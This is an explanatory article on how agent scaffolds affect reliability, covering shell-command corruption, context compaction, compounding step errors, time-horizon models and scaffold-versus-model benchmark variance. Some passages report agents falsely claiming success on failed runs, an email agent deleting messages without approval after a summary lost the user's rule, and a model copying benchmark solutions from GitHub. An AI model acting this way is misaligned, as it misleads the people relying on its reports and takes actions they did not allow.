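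The researchers replayed 47,828 shell calls from the everyday work of six developers on Windows. Rerunning the old commands would have been unsafe, so they replaced the receiving program with one that only reports what it received. Claude Code's Bash tool, which runs shell commands, altered 12.0% of the calls that contained double backslashes, embedded blocks of text or at least 1,000 characters. No other Bash calls changed in the replay, so the tool altered about 2.8% of all Bash calls. Where it had merged backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases.

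Whether commands reach the shell intact depends heavily on how the scaffold starts the shell. On Linux, all commands that a scaffold passed to the shell as a single argument arrived intact, including more than 161,000 calls from Codex. Scaffolds that typed commands into a terminal, or rewrote them before passing them on, altered some of them.

These faults are easy to blame on the model. Of 426 calls that failed with a Bash or Python parsing error, the path to the program caused 306 and the model caused 84, while the other 36 failed in a further program that the command had started. Every error message referred to the model's text. A language model that judged 102 failures from the records of the runs attributed 97 to the agent's model, but human reviewers traced 56 of the 102 to the path. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) examined bug reports about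 faults that appear only when a particular model reply triggers an abnormal reaction in the scaffold. Users often asked for safeguards in the scaffold, while developers sometimes blamed the model.

A misleading error can also make the model abandon a correct command. In one test, 13 models each tried three times to save a code change with a message containing quotation marks. All wrote a correct command, but the Windows shell, PowerShell, mangled it. Only one of the 39 runs saved the intended message, and in 19 the model falsely claimed success.

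INTACT, Yang and colleagues' repair, puts the command in a file or an encoded form that the faulty stage doesn't interpret, and blocks the call if no such form exists. It fixed 137 of 173 failed tasks in which a call had been altered, with the models' recorded actions unchanged. Showing the model both versions of the call made no significant difference, which is good evidence that the fix belongs in the scaffold. The team has a stake in the result because it has built INTACT into a commercial product, but anyone can check the fault by comparing the command sent with the command received.

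### When may the loop stop?

In a broader set of tests, mostly with older open models, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs as completed. A loop that ends whenever the model stops calling tools would accept all of those reports.

The loop may also end because of a step limit, a spending cap, a safety refusal or the user's Stop button. Joshi wants the scaffold to record exactly one reason each time and to show it to the user unless the run finished normally. Otherwise, a run that stopped halfway looks the same as one that succeeded. A weaker model may write that it will now start the upgrade without making the tool call. Crewroom then prompts it to continue, at most three times, and shows the user each prompt.

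Some scaffolds require the model to call a finishing tool so that code can first check for unfinished background work. This can have odd side effects, as in Crewroom, where a small model sometimes wrote its closing message, called the tool and then wrote the message again in other words. Joshi tried several fixes with ten runs each. The duplicates appeared in three runs before any change, in five after the prompt told the model not to repeat itself, and in none after a rule in the display code removed them. The instruction didn't solve the problem, though ten runs are too few to show that it made things worse.

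### What a summary leaves out

Suppose the user began the session by asking the agent not to restart anything before 6 p.m. The rule exists only in the message list, and compaction may remove it while keeping the goal of upgrading the server.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an email agent whose user asked for suggestions about what to delete and told it not to act until instructed. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a message such as "continue" led to unapproved deletions in 30 sessions. The compaction summary had lost the rule in 75 sessions, and 28 of these (37%) ended in deletions, compared with two of the 25 sessions (8%) in which the rule survived. Repeating the rule after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so losing the text explains much of the harm but not all. *Governance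 Decay* (2026) likewise distinguishes rules that compaction deletes from rules that lose their influence while still present in a long context.

Wang and colleagues used a fairly small open model, gpt-oss-120b, for the email test. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied stronger models on long programming tasks. One benchmark asked agents to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access and no wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the models were explicitly told to keep constraints. Each new summary drew on the last, so a lost rule could rarely be recovered. The number of rules lost per summary ranged from 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

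In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of users' statements about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues argue that this is because an agent can work out a program's purpose from its files, but the files usually don't show what the user prohibited.

Task scores hardly reveal this loss. For the two models with context windows of about a million tokens (a token is a short piece of text), scores barely changed when compaction happened earlier and more often. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, seemed to lose facts it needed. Its score for reproducing research papers was 0.38 when compaction began at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it began at 260,000 or later. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) also found that managing the context mainly made runs longer without changing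 much about how agents worked. Neither result shows that agents kept following their rules, because an agent can ignore them and still get full marks on a benchmark. But Salle and colleagues didn't find that lost rules caused cheating, which began before the first compaction in their runs.

The most promising remedy is to keep rules out of the summary. Wang and colleagues extracted the rules separately and attached them to each compacted context. This preserved over 90% of the rules in their three controlled settings, while the ordinary summarisers kept 17% on average. Joshi similarly requires the scaffold to reload standing rules from their source files and to keep the user's typed messages word for word, up to a size limit. Even so, when a user made a decision by clicking an option, Crewroom stored it as a tool result, and compaction dropped it.

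### One system, scored by its builder

Joshi condensed the 30 decisions into a checklist and applied it to Crewroom, which met 11 items and failed 14. The other five weren't tested, including the one on what survives a summary. One counterexample was enough to fail an item, and some faults counted against two items, so the 14 failures come from 12 distinct observations. For eight of the 14, Crewroom's own test suite already included a passing test of the main rule, but another part of the item didn't hold. Developers who test only the main rule could easily miss such faults.

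The score is weak evidence about scaffolds in general. Joshi wrote the rules, built the system, set the marking scheme and did the marking alone. The rules came largely from Crewroom's own failures, so they favour its design. The tests used scripted replies instead of a real model, in a mode with no user present, and most scenarios ran only once. Crewroom is private and the test materials are unpublished, so nobody else can repeat the exercise. Even so, the failures are more convincing than the passes, because a builder has little reason to invent faults and one successful run can't show that a rule always holds.

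## How reliable can a task of many steps be?

One altered command or forgotten rule can ruin a run, and a longer run has more steps where this can happen. The simplest way to calculate the effect is to treat a task as a chain of n steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, and failures on different steps are independent, the probabilities multiply. Two steps both succeed with probability p × p, and all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ.

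If an agent has to upgrade 100 servers and gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets all 100 right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. By the same formula, an agent that has to finish a 50-step job 90% of the time must get each step right with probability 0.9^(1/50), or about 99.8%, which allows one failure in roughly 475 steps.

### What checking and retrying add

A less reliable agent that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time finishes the task with probability 0.9²⁰, about 12%. Suppose the scaffold checks every result and allows one retry per step. If the checker is perfect and the second attempt is independent of the first, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. The task then succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, about 82%, and the agent makes only 10% more attempts on average.

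Most checkers miss some errors. Suppose this one accepts every correct result but also a fifth of the wrong ones, and the scaffold retries until the checker accepts something. Each attempt is correct with probability 0.9, wrong but accepted with probability 0.02, and rejected with probability 0.08. The step therefore ends correctly with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.02), or 97.8%. The probability that all 20 steps end correctly is 64%.

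Unlimited retries with this checker therefore do worse than one retry with a perfect checker. They also do little better than a single retry with the same flawed checker, which gives 57%. Even with unlimited retries, the checker would have to catch about 95% of wrong results for the whole task to succeed 90% of the time. A developer with such a checker should usually improve it before raising the retry limit. Xu counts retries among the hidden costs that complicate the evaluation of agents. Repeating a step that has side effects can also do damage.

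### When errors share a cause

These calculations assume that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. Suppose instead that half of the failures come from steps the agent can never get right, perhaps because a tool description is wrong. The average step still succeeds 90% of the time at the first attempt, but one retry with a perfect checker would raise the task's success rate to only 34%, not 82%, and unlimited retries would raise it to 36%. The Windows shell that mangled quotation marks caused failures of this kind, so neither another attempt nor another model would have helped much.

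Shared causes of failure can also make pⁿ too low an estimate. If an agent misreads the task at the start of one run in ten and then fails every step, but gets every step right in the other nine runs, each step succeeds 90% of the time on average, and so does the whole 20-step task. Estimating the reliability of a task therefore requires knowing whether failures cluster in the same runs, as well as the average reliability of a step.

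The formula is also too pessimistic if the agent can recover, because it treats the first error as final. In the 100-server job, an agent that repaired four out of five of its errors would have an effective step reliability of 99.8%, and its chance of finishing correctly would rise from 37% to 82%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined records of failed runs for this kind of recovery. It found that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions, but that agents still struggled in environments without clear feedback. To recover, an agent needs some sign that a step went wrong and a way to undo it, and an agent that has deleted a user's emails may have neither.

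### A million steps without an error

Where no good checker exists, a scaffold can take a vote among repeated model calls, as some scripted flows do. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this to an extreme with a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Even a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has effectively no chance of completing them all without an error.

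MAKER makes a separate model call for each move. The call contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The scaffold repeats the call until one answer is ahead of every other by d votes. If the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d).

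For p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 moves, so the chance of solving the whole puzzle is 34%. A lead of four votes raises this to 98.9%. Because each extra vote makes an error about 99 times rarer, the necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Small steps are essential because, if each call had to produce several moves, two votes would agree only if their whole sequences matched, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

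Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and required a lead of three votes. It completed all the moves without an error, which shows that a per-step error rate need not limit the length of a task.

The errors weren't fully independent, though. In a pilot with 10,000 random positions, two sets of answers had no errors in common. If errors in the full run had also been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The researchers found many more such moves when they kept very long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER therefore discards replies that are over 750 tokens or in the wrong format, on the theory that the model's reasoning had already gone wrong. This removed some of the shared errors. Scaffold developers also have reason to be wary of repairing malformed output,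 because its content may also be wrong.

The puzzle suits the method unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, the steps were known in advance, each had one correct answer that code could compare exactly, and nothing happened in the outside world before the vote was over. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary program can also solve the puzzle. They wanted to test execution, and they leave open how a system could find such a decomposition itself. Voting also works only if the correct answer is the most common one. In the triage flow that forced a backup alert into one of three unsuitable categories, every additional vote would have been for a wrong label. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) places MAKER within a general theory of error correction but leaves out debates between agents, in which an agent can send persuasive, confident messages that are wrong.

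### Two scores for the same agent

For most tasks, nobody knows the reliability of each step, so developers run the whole task several times and count the successes. They can summarise the counts in two very different ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

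An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent runs (pass@5) and a 17% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). Pass@k is the right measure when failed runs do little harm and someone can recognise a success, as in a search for a security hole, where one good run may be enough. Pass^k is the right measure for an agent that issues refunds, because it has to get each one right.

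Both scores can be estimated by counting. Suppose a developer runs a task n times and sees c successes. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the n runs, where C(n, k) is the number of combinations. Of these groups, C(c, k) contain only successes and C(n − c, k) contain only failures. The estimates are therefore

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

With seven successes in ten runs and k = 3, there are 120 possible groups of three runs. Of these, 35 contain only successes, so pass^3 is about 29%, and one contains only failures, so pass@3 is about 99%. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, notes that the pass^3 estimate is unbiased if the runs are independent and k is no larger than n, the number of runs. Raising the observed success rate to the power k gives results that are too high on average. For a task with a true success rate of 50% and only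 two runs, this method gives an average pass^2 of 37.5%, while the true value is 25%.

The developer should calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task and then average them. One agent might succeed half the time on every task, while another always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have an average success rate of 50%. The first has a pass@3 of 87.5% and a pass^3 of 12.5%, while the second scores 50% on both.

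Real agents fall between these extremes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near the limit of its ability, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. "Always" here means in all six of METR's runs per task. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time still has a 53% chance of succeeding in all six. A developer would need about 300 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent is at least 99% reliable on a task.

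### Does task length predict success?

METR sorts its tasks by how long they take a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, according to a curve fitted to its results. The length refers to human working time, and the agent usually needs much less. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a very simple rule could explain these curves. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, which survival analysis calls a constant hazard. If T is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is

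S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

This model is pⁿ with n measured in minutes of human work instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds on 50% of one-day tasks succeeds on 25% of two-day tasks. Under the model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. Ord thought the good fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that agents were poor at recovering from a failure in any of them.

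In METR's first results, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, while a constant hazard predicts about three times. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), in which s sets the scale and κ determines how the hazard changes over time. A κ of 1 gives Ord's model, and a lower value means that failure becomes less likely as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and a value of about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the correction in February 2026, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard.

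The choice of curve matters most where users want high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the two models give these limits:

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Falling hazard, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic. By Ord's account, it fits about as well as the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer. The data aren't enough to tell which curve is right. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

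Zhao's analysis shows that a falling curve does not establish a falling hazard. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on each task, with a half-life of eight hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. It succeeds on 58% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, it would succeed on 34% of two-hour tasks (58% squared), but it succeeds on 45%, because nearly all of its successes at that length come from the easier half. The hazard appears to fall although it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proves that a curve of METR's type is compatible even with a rising hazard.

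Repeated runs can help separate these explanations. With a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task carry as much risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long one does. If the hazard falls during a task, both short runs have to get through the riskier early part, so the single task with the same chance of success is more than twice as long. If the hazard rises, that task is less than twice as long. This holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks as long as the mixture is the same at every length.

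Zhao applied the test to METR's two public releases of individual run results and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. When Zhao compared runs launched at different times, the 95% intervals indicated a rising hazard for the five strongest models in the older release, and for three of the five strong models that could be tested this way in the newer one. But none of the ten strong models showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people. Merlet Echavarría, whose work Zhao cites, found that the horizon for four successes in a row was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for one, whereas a constant hazard implies a factor of four. An apparent rise could mean that errors accumulate during a run, or that human time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for an agent. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to distinguish these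 explanations.

Other evidence fits badly with a simple rule based on human time. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human work. Under Ord's original model, an agent that solved 90% of two-minute tasks would solve only 21% of 30-minute ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that take four to eight. Because doubling a task's length squares the chance of success in Ord's model, it would predict 21% for the longer tasks. As Zhao's argument implies, a mixture of easy and hard work could explain the difference between 21% and 35% without any change in the hazard during a task.

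The horizons are also uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the rate of improvement hardly changed. In its list of results to May 2026, METR described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its existing tasks.

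METR has since extended its evaluations in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Longer tasks should help locate the best models' 50% horizons, but they won't help much in measuring 99% reliability, which depends on results from short tasks. For now, Ord's rule is a reasonable rough guide near the 50% horizon, but not a sound basis for promising 99% reliability.

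### Has reliability kept pace with accuracy?

An agent can be unreliable in ways that a success rate doesn't capture. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into twelve measures.

| Dimension | How the researchers tested it | Measures |
|---|---|---|
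| Consistency | Five runs of each task | Agreement in outcome, in the mix of actions and in their order; stability of cost and time |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Success rate compared with undisturbed runs, for each disturbance |
| Predictability | The agent rates its confidence after each task | Match between confidence and success rate; separation of successes from failures; Brier score, which combines the two |
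| Safety | A language model looks for broken rules | Share of tasks without violations; severity of the violations |

Outcome consistency on each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three succeed. The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Safety is kept separate because, if an agent behaves well 99% of the time, an average could hide the catastrophic harm it does in the remaining 1%.

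Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing and working with files. In τ-bench, agents handle customer requests such as refunds and booking changes. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because the other 24 contained errors. Removing those tasks raised accuracy considerably and made agents look better calibrated, because the faulty tasks had penalised confident, correct answers.

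Over those 24 months, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents often failed on repeat runs of tasks they had already solved, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but some could fail when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. The newest models' confidence matched their success rate more closely, and they broke fewer rules. On GAIA, however, they were not noticeably better than earlier models at telling their own successes from their failures, and some were worse.

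Part of the slow progress comes from how Rabanser and colleagues define reliability. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time drops from 1 to 0 on outcome consistency, although its pass^k rises. They intended this, to separate reliability from capability, but a user may reasonably prefer the model that sometimes succeeds. Measured by task length, reliability did keep pace with capability. In METR's original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, so the length of task that agents could complete 80% of the time grew about as fast as the length they could complete half the time. Neither finding means that current agents are dependable enough to work unchecked on long tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and they acknowledge that a different one could produce a qualitatively different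 reliability profile.

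## How much does the scaffold change what the same model achieves?

Rabanser and colleagues' caveat about using one scaffold applies to most published agent scores. A model and a scaffold produce the score together, but leaderboards usually list it under the model's name. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) argued that the scaffold often matters more than the model when frontier models of similar ability attempt long tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) attributed 0.3% of the variance in its results to the scaffold and 2.7% to the model. The two results are compatible because the papers compared very different sets of models and scaffolds and divided up different kinds of variance.

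### Scripts and loops in early coding agents

SWE-bench gives an agent a real issue from a software project and runs hidden tests on its fix. SWE-agent, published in 2024, attempted these issues using an agent loop and commands designed for a language model. Guo and colleagues credit it with the first experimental evidence that a better interface can substantially raise the same model's scores.

A scripted flow called Agentless then beat SWE-agent when both used GPT-4o. In Agentless, the model locates the fault, drafts patches and selects one with the help of tests, in an order set by code. Wang and Huang (2026) cite it in *Mingbird* as a case where a deliberately narrow scaffold outperformed more autonomous ones. Agentless probably did better because GPT-4o often strayed from the task in long runs, and the script prevented many of its mistakes by removing most of its choices.

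With later models, simple loops became very effective. The SWE-agent developers later released a tiny agent called mini-SWE-agent. In Dan and colleagues' tests, it solved 97.5% of 642 software tasks with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. They didn't run Agentless, so the tests don't show how a script would do with the same model. But a strong model evidently no longer needs a script to fix most issues of this kind.

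### Dividing a score between model and scaffold

Suppose researchers run several models under several scaffolds and write B(M, H) for the average score of model M under scaffold H. Zhang and colleagues split the variance of these scores into three parts:

Var(B) = Var_M(E_H[B]) + Var_H(E_M[B]) + interaction

The first part measures how much the models differ after averaging over scaffolds, and the second how much the scaffolds differ after averaging over models. The interaction is what remains, and it arises when some models suit some scaffolds better than others. Here is an invented example:

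| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Model B | 56% | 60% | 58% |
| Average | 53% | 65% | 59% |

The models' averages are one point either side of 59, so the model part is 1² = 1. The scaffolds' averages are six points either side, so the scaffold part is 6² = 36. Without interaction, model A would score 59 + 1 − 6 = 54% under scaffold 1, but it scores 50%. The other three scores are also four points away from their no-interaction values, so the interaction part is 4² = 16. The three parts add up to 53, of which the model accounts for 2%, the scaffold for 68% and the interaction for 30%.

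Model B leads by six points under scaffold 1, and model A leads by ten under scaffold 2. This reversal is due to the interaction between model and scaffold. Without it, model A would lead by two points under both scaffolds, however much better one scaffold was than the other.

### The experiment behind the strong claim

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench screened by people. They built three scaffolds for the purpose. The minimal one sent the whole history with every call, passed on raw error messages and never retried a failed tool. The improved one shortened the history, offered fewer tools, explained errors in a fixed format and retried temporary failures. The full one also checked the agent's work after each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. Each combination ran twice, with these average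 success rates:

| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, compared with 2.5 to 5 points for changing the model under one scaffold. Average variance was 7.8 times as high across scaffolds as across models. Behavior recorded in the logs may explain the difference. Under the minimal scaffold, agents often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else. The full scaffold caught failed edits and ineffective tests before the agent submitted its work.

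The gains from better scaffolds are convincing, because every model improved at every stage in both runs. The ratio of 7.8 is much less informative, because Zhang and colleagues chose the models for their nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and designed the scaffolds to differ. This is a fair test of their claim, which covers only comparable models, but a buyer choosing between a strong model and a weak one faces a different problem. Even the full scaffold may not have been very good, since GPT-5.4 scored only 63.5% with it on a benchmark that, according to Dan and colleagues, frontier systems have saturated.

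In six of nine comparisons of two models under two scaffolds, the model that did better under one scaffold did worse under the other. This is not strong evidence of an interaction between model and scaffold, because six reversals would occur 47% of the time if the three models were equally good and chance alone decided their order under each scaffold.

Zhang and colleagues support their claim with an argument from control theory, the study of systems that correct themselves through feedback. They argue that a better model makes fewer mistakes, but the scaffold, as the controller, determines how the system responds to each one. This overstates the scaffold's role. In the ten pairs of runs from *Finding the Right Fit*, the scaffold's feedback usually decided the outcome, but the model initiated 180 of 192 responses to a failure.

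### Large gaps on public leaderboards

Public results show even larger differences. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% with Claude Code. The six leading models all scored between 41.0% and 45.9% under SEAL, so changing the scaffold changed Opus 4.5's score by about twice the gap between the first and sixth models. Zhang and colleagues took these figures from a leaderboard run by the company Morph. They also cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of software tasks with SWE-agent and 34% with a general-purpose scaffold.

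These comparisons are observational, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Different teams built the scaffolds, with different budgets and tuning. The software benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, also had problems. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of its 731 public tasks. They also found that one frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that only 237 of those successes remained when they blocked GitHub. A scaffold can therefore raise a score just by allowing network access. That may not explain any of Opus 4.5's 9.5-point gain, but we can't rule it out from the published scores.

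METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no statistically significant gain from using a commercial scaffold with the same model. On METR's own tasks with Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a very simple loop in 50.7% of resamples of the results, which is effectively a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's more elaborate scaffold in 14.5% of resamples, and that difference wasn't significant either. METR points out that people mostly use the commercial products interactively, while its tasks run without a user. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help when there was no user to reply.

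### Small differences in success, larger ones in cost

Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models under mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode on all 642 repaired tasks. GLM-5.3's best and worst scores were 0.9 points apart and Kimi K3's were 1.7 points apart. Inkling, a weaker model, solved 84.1% with Pi and 91.6% with OpenCode. Across all the runs, differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded. The model, the scaffold and their interaction together explained about 3%, and the remaining 65% was variation between individual runs.

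This study is careful and uses many more tasks than most, but it is less able to detect an effect. Two models solved over 95% of the tasks under every scaffold, so a better scaffold could add only a few points to their scores. All three scaffolds were also working products, unlike the deliberately bare one in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, reached a similar conclusion from more than 25,000 runs on tasks in eight scientific domains. The language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that their statistical model explained, and the scaffold for 1.5%. However, they compared three language models that differ greatly in ability (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b) and only two scaffolds, both simple loops, one based on ReAct and the other on structured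 tool calls. This made it almost inevitable that the language model would explain more of the variance than the scaffold.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, measured cost and success for two models under three open-source scaffolds. They ran each of 50 command-line tasks once per combination of model and scaffold. For the same model, success rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points, though the solved counts elsewhere in the paper imply up to 10. The 95% interval for the largest difference ran from 0 to 18 points, so the experiment was too small to show that the scaffold made little difference to success.

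The headline result was that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but this ratio is probably much too high. With one of the models, Goose's totals average about 13,000 tokens per task, or some 750 for each of its 18 turns, which seems far too few if every call resends the instructions, tool descriptions and history. Goose reported only a single total, while the figures for the other two scaffolds included prompts, outputs and cached text, so the comparison may mix two ways of counting. Vats and Golev counted tokens in the same way for OpenCode and OpenHands, and those counts differed by a factor of 1.4 with one model and 1.8 with the other.

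In other studies, changing the scaffold changed token use or cost by a factor of about two to four. In Dan and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent, and its success rate was nearly the same. In *Finding the Right Fit*, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task with Pi and $19.94 with DeepSeek Harness, and it scored eight points higher with Pi. For a company that runs thousands of tasks a day, that difference in cost could easily matter more than two points of accuracy.

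### When a model and a scaffold fit badly

Averaging results across models can hide a scaffold's large effects on particular models. *Finding the Right Fit* paired five models with four scaffolds on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks with OpenHands and 19 with Pi, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 with OpenHands and 38 with Pi. Claude therefore led by 8 percentage points with OpenHands but trailed by 30 with Pi. Each pair ran each task only once, so Claude's five-task lead with OpenHands could be luck, but the 38-point swing between scaffolds is hard to explain by luck.

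Pi sets no default time limit on commands, but GPT-6 Astra usually set its own, so the missing default did less harm. In OpenHands, Kimi K3 kept sending an edit request without the required text. OpenHands stops runs that repeat a failing action, and it stopped 48 of Kimi's runs this way across three benchmarks. Kimi avoided the error in another scaffold, which had separate tools for writing and editing files. A developer's own scaffold wasn't consistently the best for its model. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of the three benchmarks, while Codex didn't give GPT its highest score on any of them.

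*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models under seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks, again with one run each. For nine models, the best and worst scaffolds were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart on a 100-point scale that gives partial credit. For Qwen3.8-27B, a small model, the gap was 39.2 points. Models with higher average scores generally varied less between scaffolds. Small models may depend even more on software that detects when they have stopped too early. Wang and Huang report that a two-billion-parameter model scored 0.821 out of 1 with their Mingbird scaffold and 0.271 with the best of three alternatives. Because they built Mingbird, the size of the gap needs independent confirmation. But the runs with the other scaffolds do suggest that the model stopped too early, since it scored zero in 31 of 54 runs and nearly all 54 ended within two minutes despite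 a budget of at least 90 minutes.

Even strong models can do worse with a scaffold that doesn't suit them. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 67 office tasks involving several languages. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 with Claude Code but 0.698 with Codex, while GLM-5.1's scores varied by no more than 0.009 across all four scaffolds. The paper labels these scores Pass@1, but they are average partial-credit grades from the best of three runs, so they don't give the chance that one run succeeds. Taking the best of three attempts at each task narrows Opus 4.8's gap from 0.225 to 0.141. Part of its trouble with Codex was therefore inconsistency, as it could do some tasks but not every time.

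Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before running the experiment that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. The results for Claude Opus 4.7 contradicted this, as its scores on harder questions differed by up to 28 points between three scaffolds. That figure excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so Starace can't separate the effect of the control structure from the effect of the tools.

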